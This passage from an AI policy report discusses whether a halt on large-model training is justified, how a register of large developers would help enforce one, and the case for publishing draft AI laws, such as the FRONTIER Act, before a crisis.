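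If they are right and other countries would halt too, a halt would not be too broad by this report's standard, because no narrower measure would give similar protection. In August 2025, they wrote on their website that the world had met earlier warning signs with "a collective shrug". The Hugging Face break-in drew a much stronger reaction, but it has not led to a federal law.

Supporters of a halt need most of the same preparation. To enforce a halt, a government would need to know which companies were training large models and have staff who could recognise a violation. The July bill would create a public register of large developers, which would be as useful for a halt as for ordinary oversight.

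The remaining dispute is about drafting laws in advance. Some campaigners want laws ready for the next disaster and plan to publicise the incidents that best support them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the unsettling precedent of American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the September 2001 attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. The two writers suggest that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in government were prepared.

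Critics see that example as illustrating their objection, since frightened legislators will not check whether a ready-made law fits the event. But officials who refuse to draft anything in advance will have to write the law during the crisis, which is usually worse. The better safeguard is to publish the draft early so opponents can criticize it while nobody is afraid. Trahan and Obernolte reworked the FRONTIER Act over seven weeks of comments and narrowed its pre-emption of state laws, according to another press release republished by Capitol Releases. They could make those changes because they had published the draft before the break-in became public.
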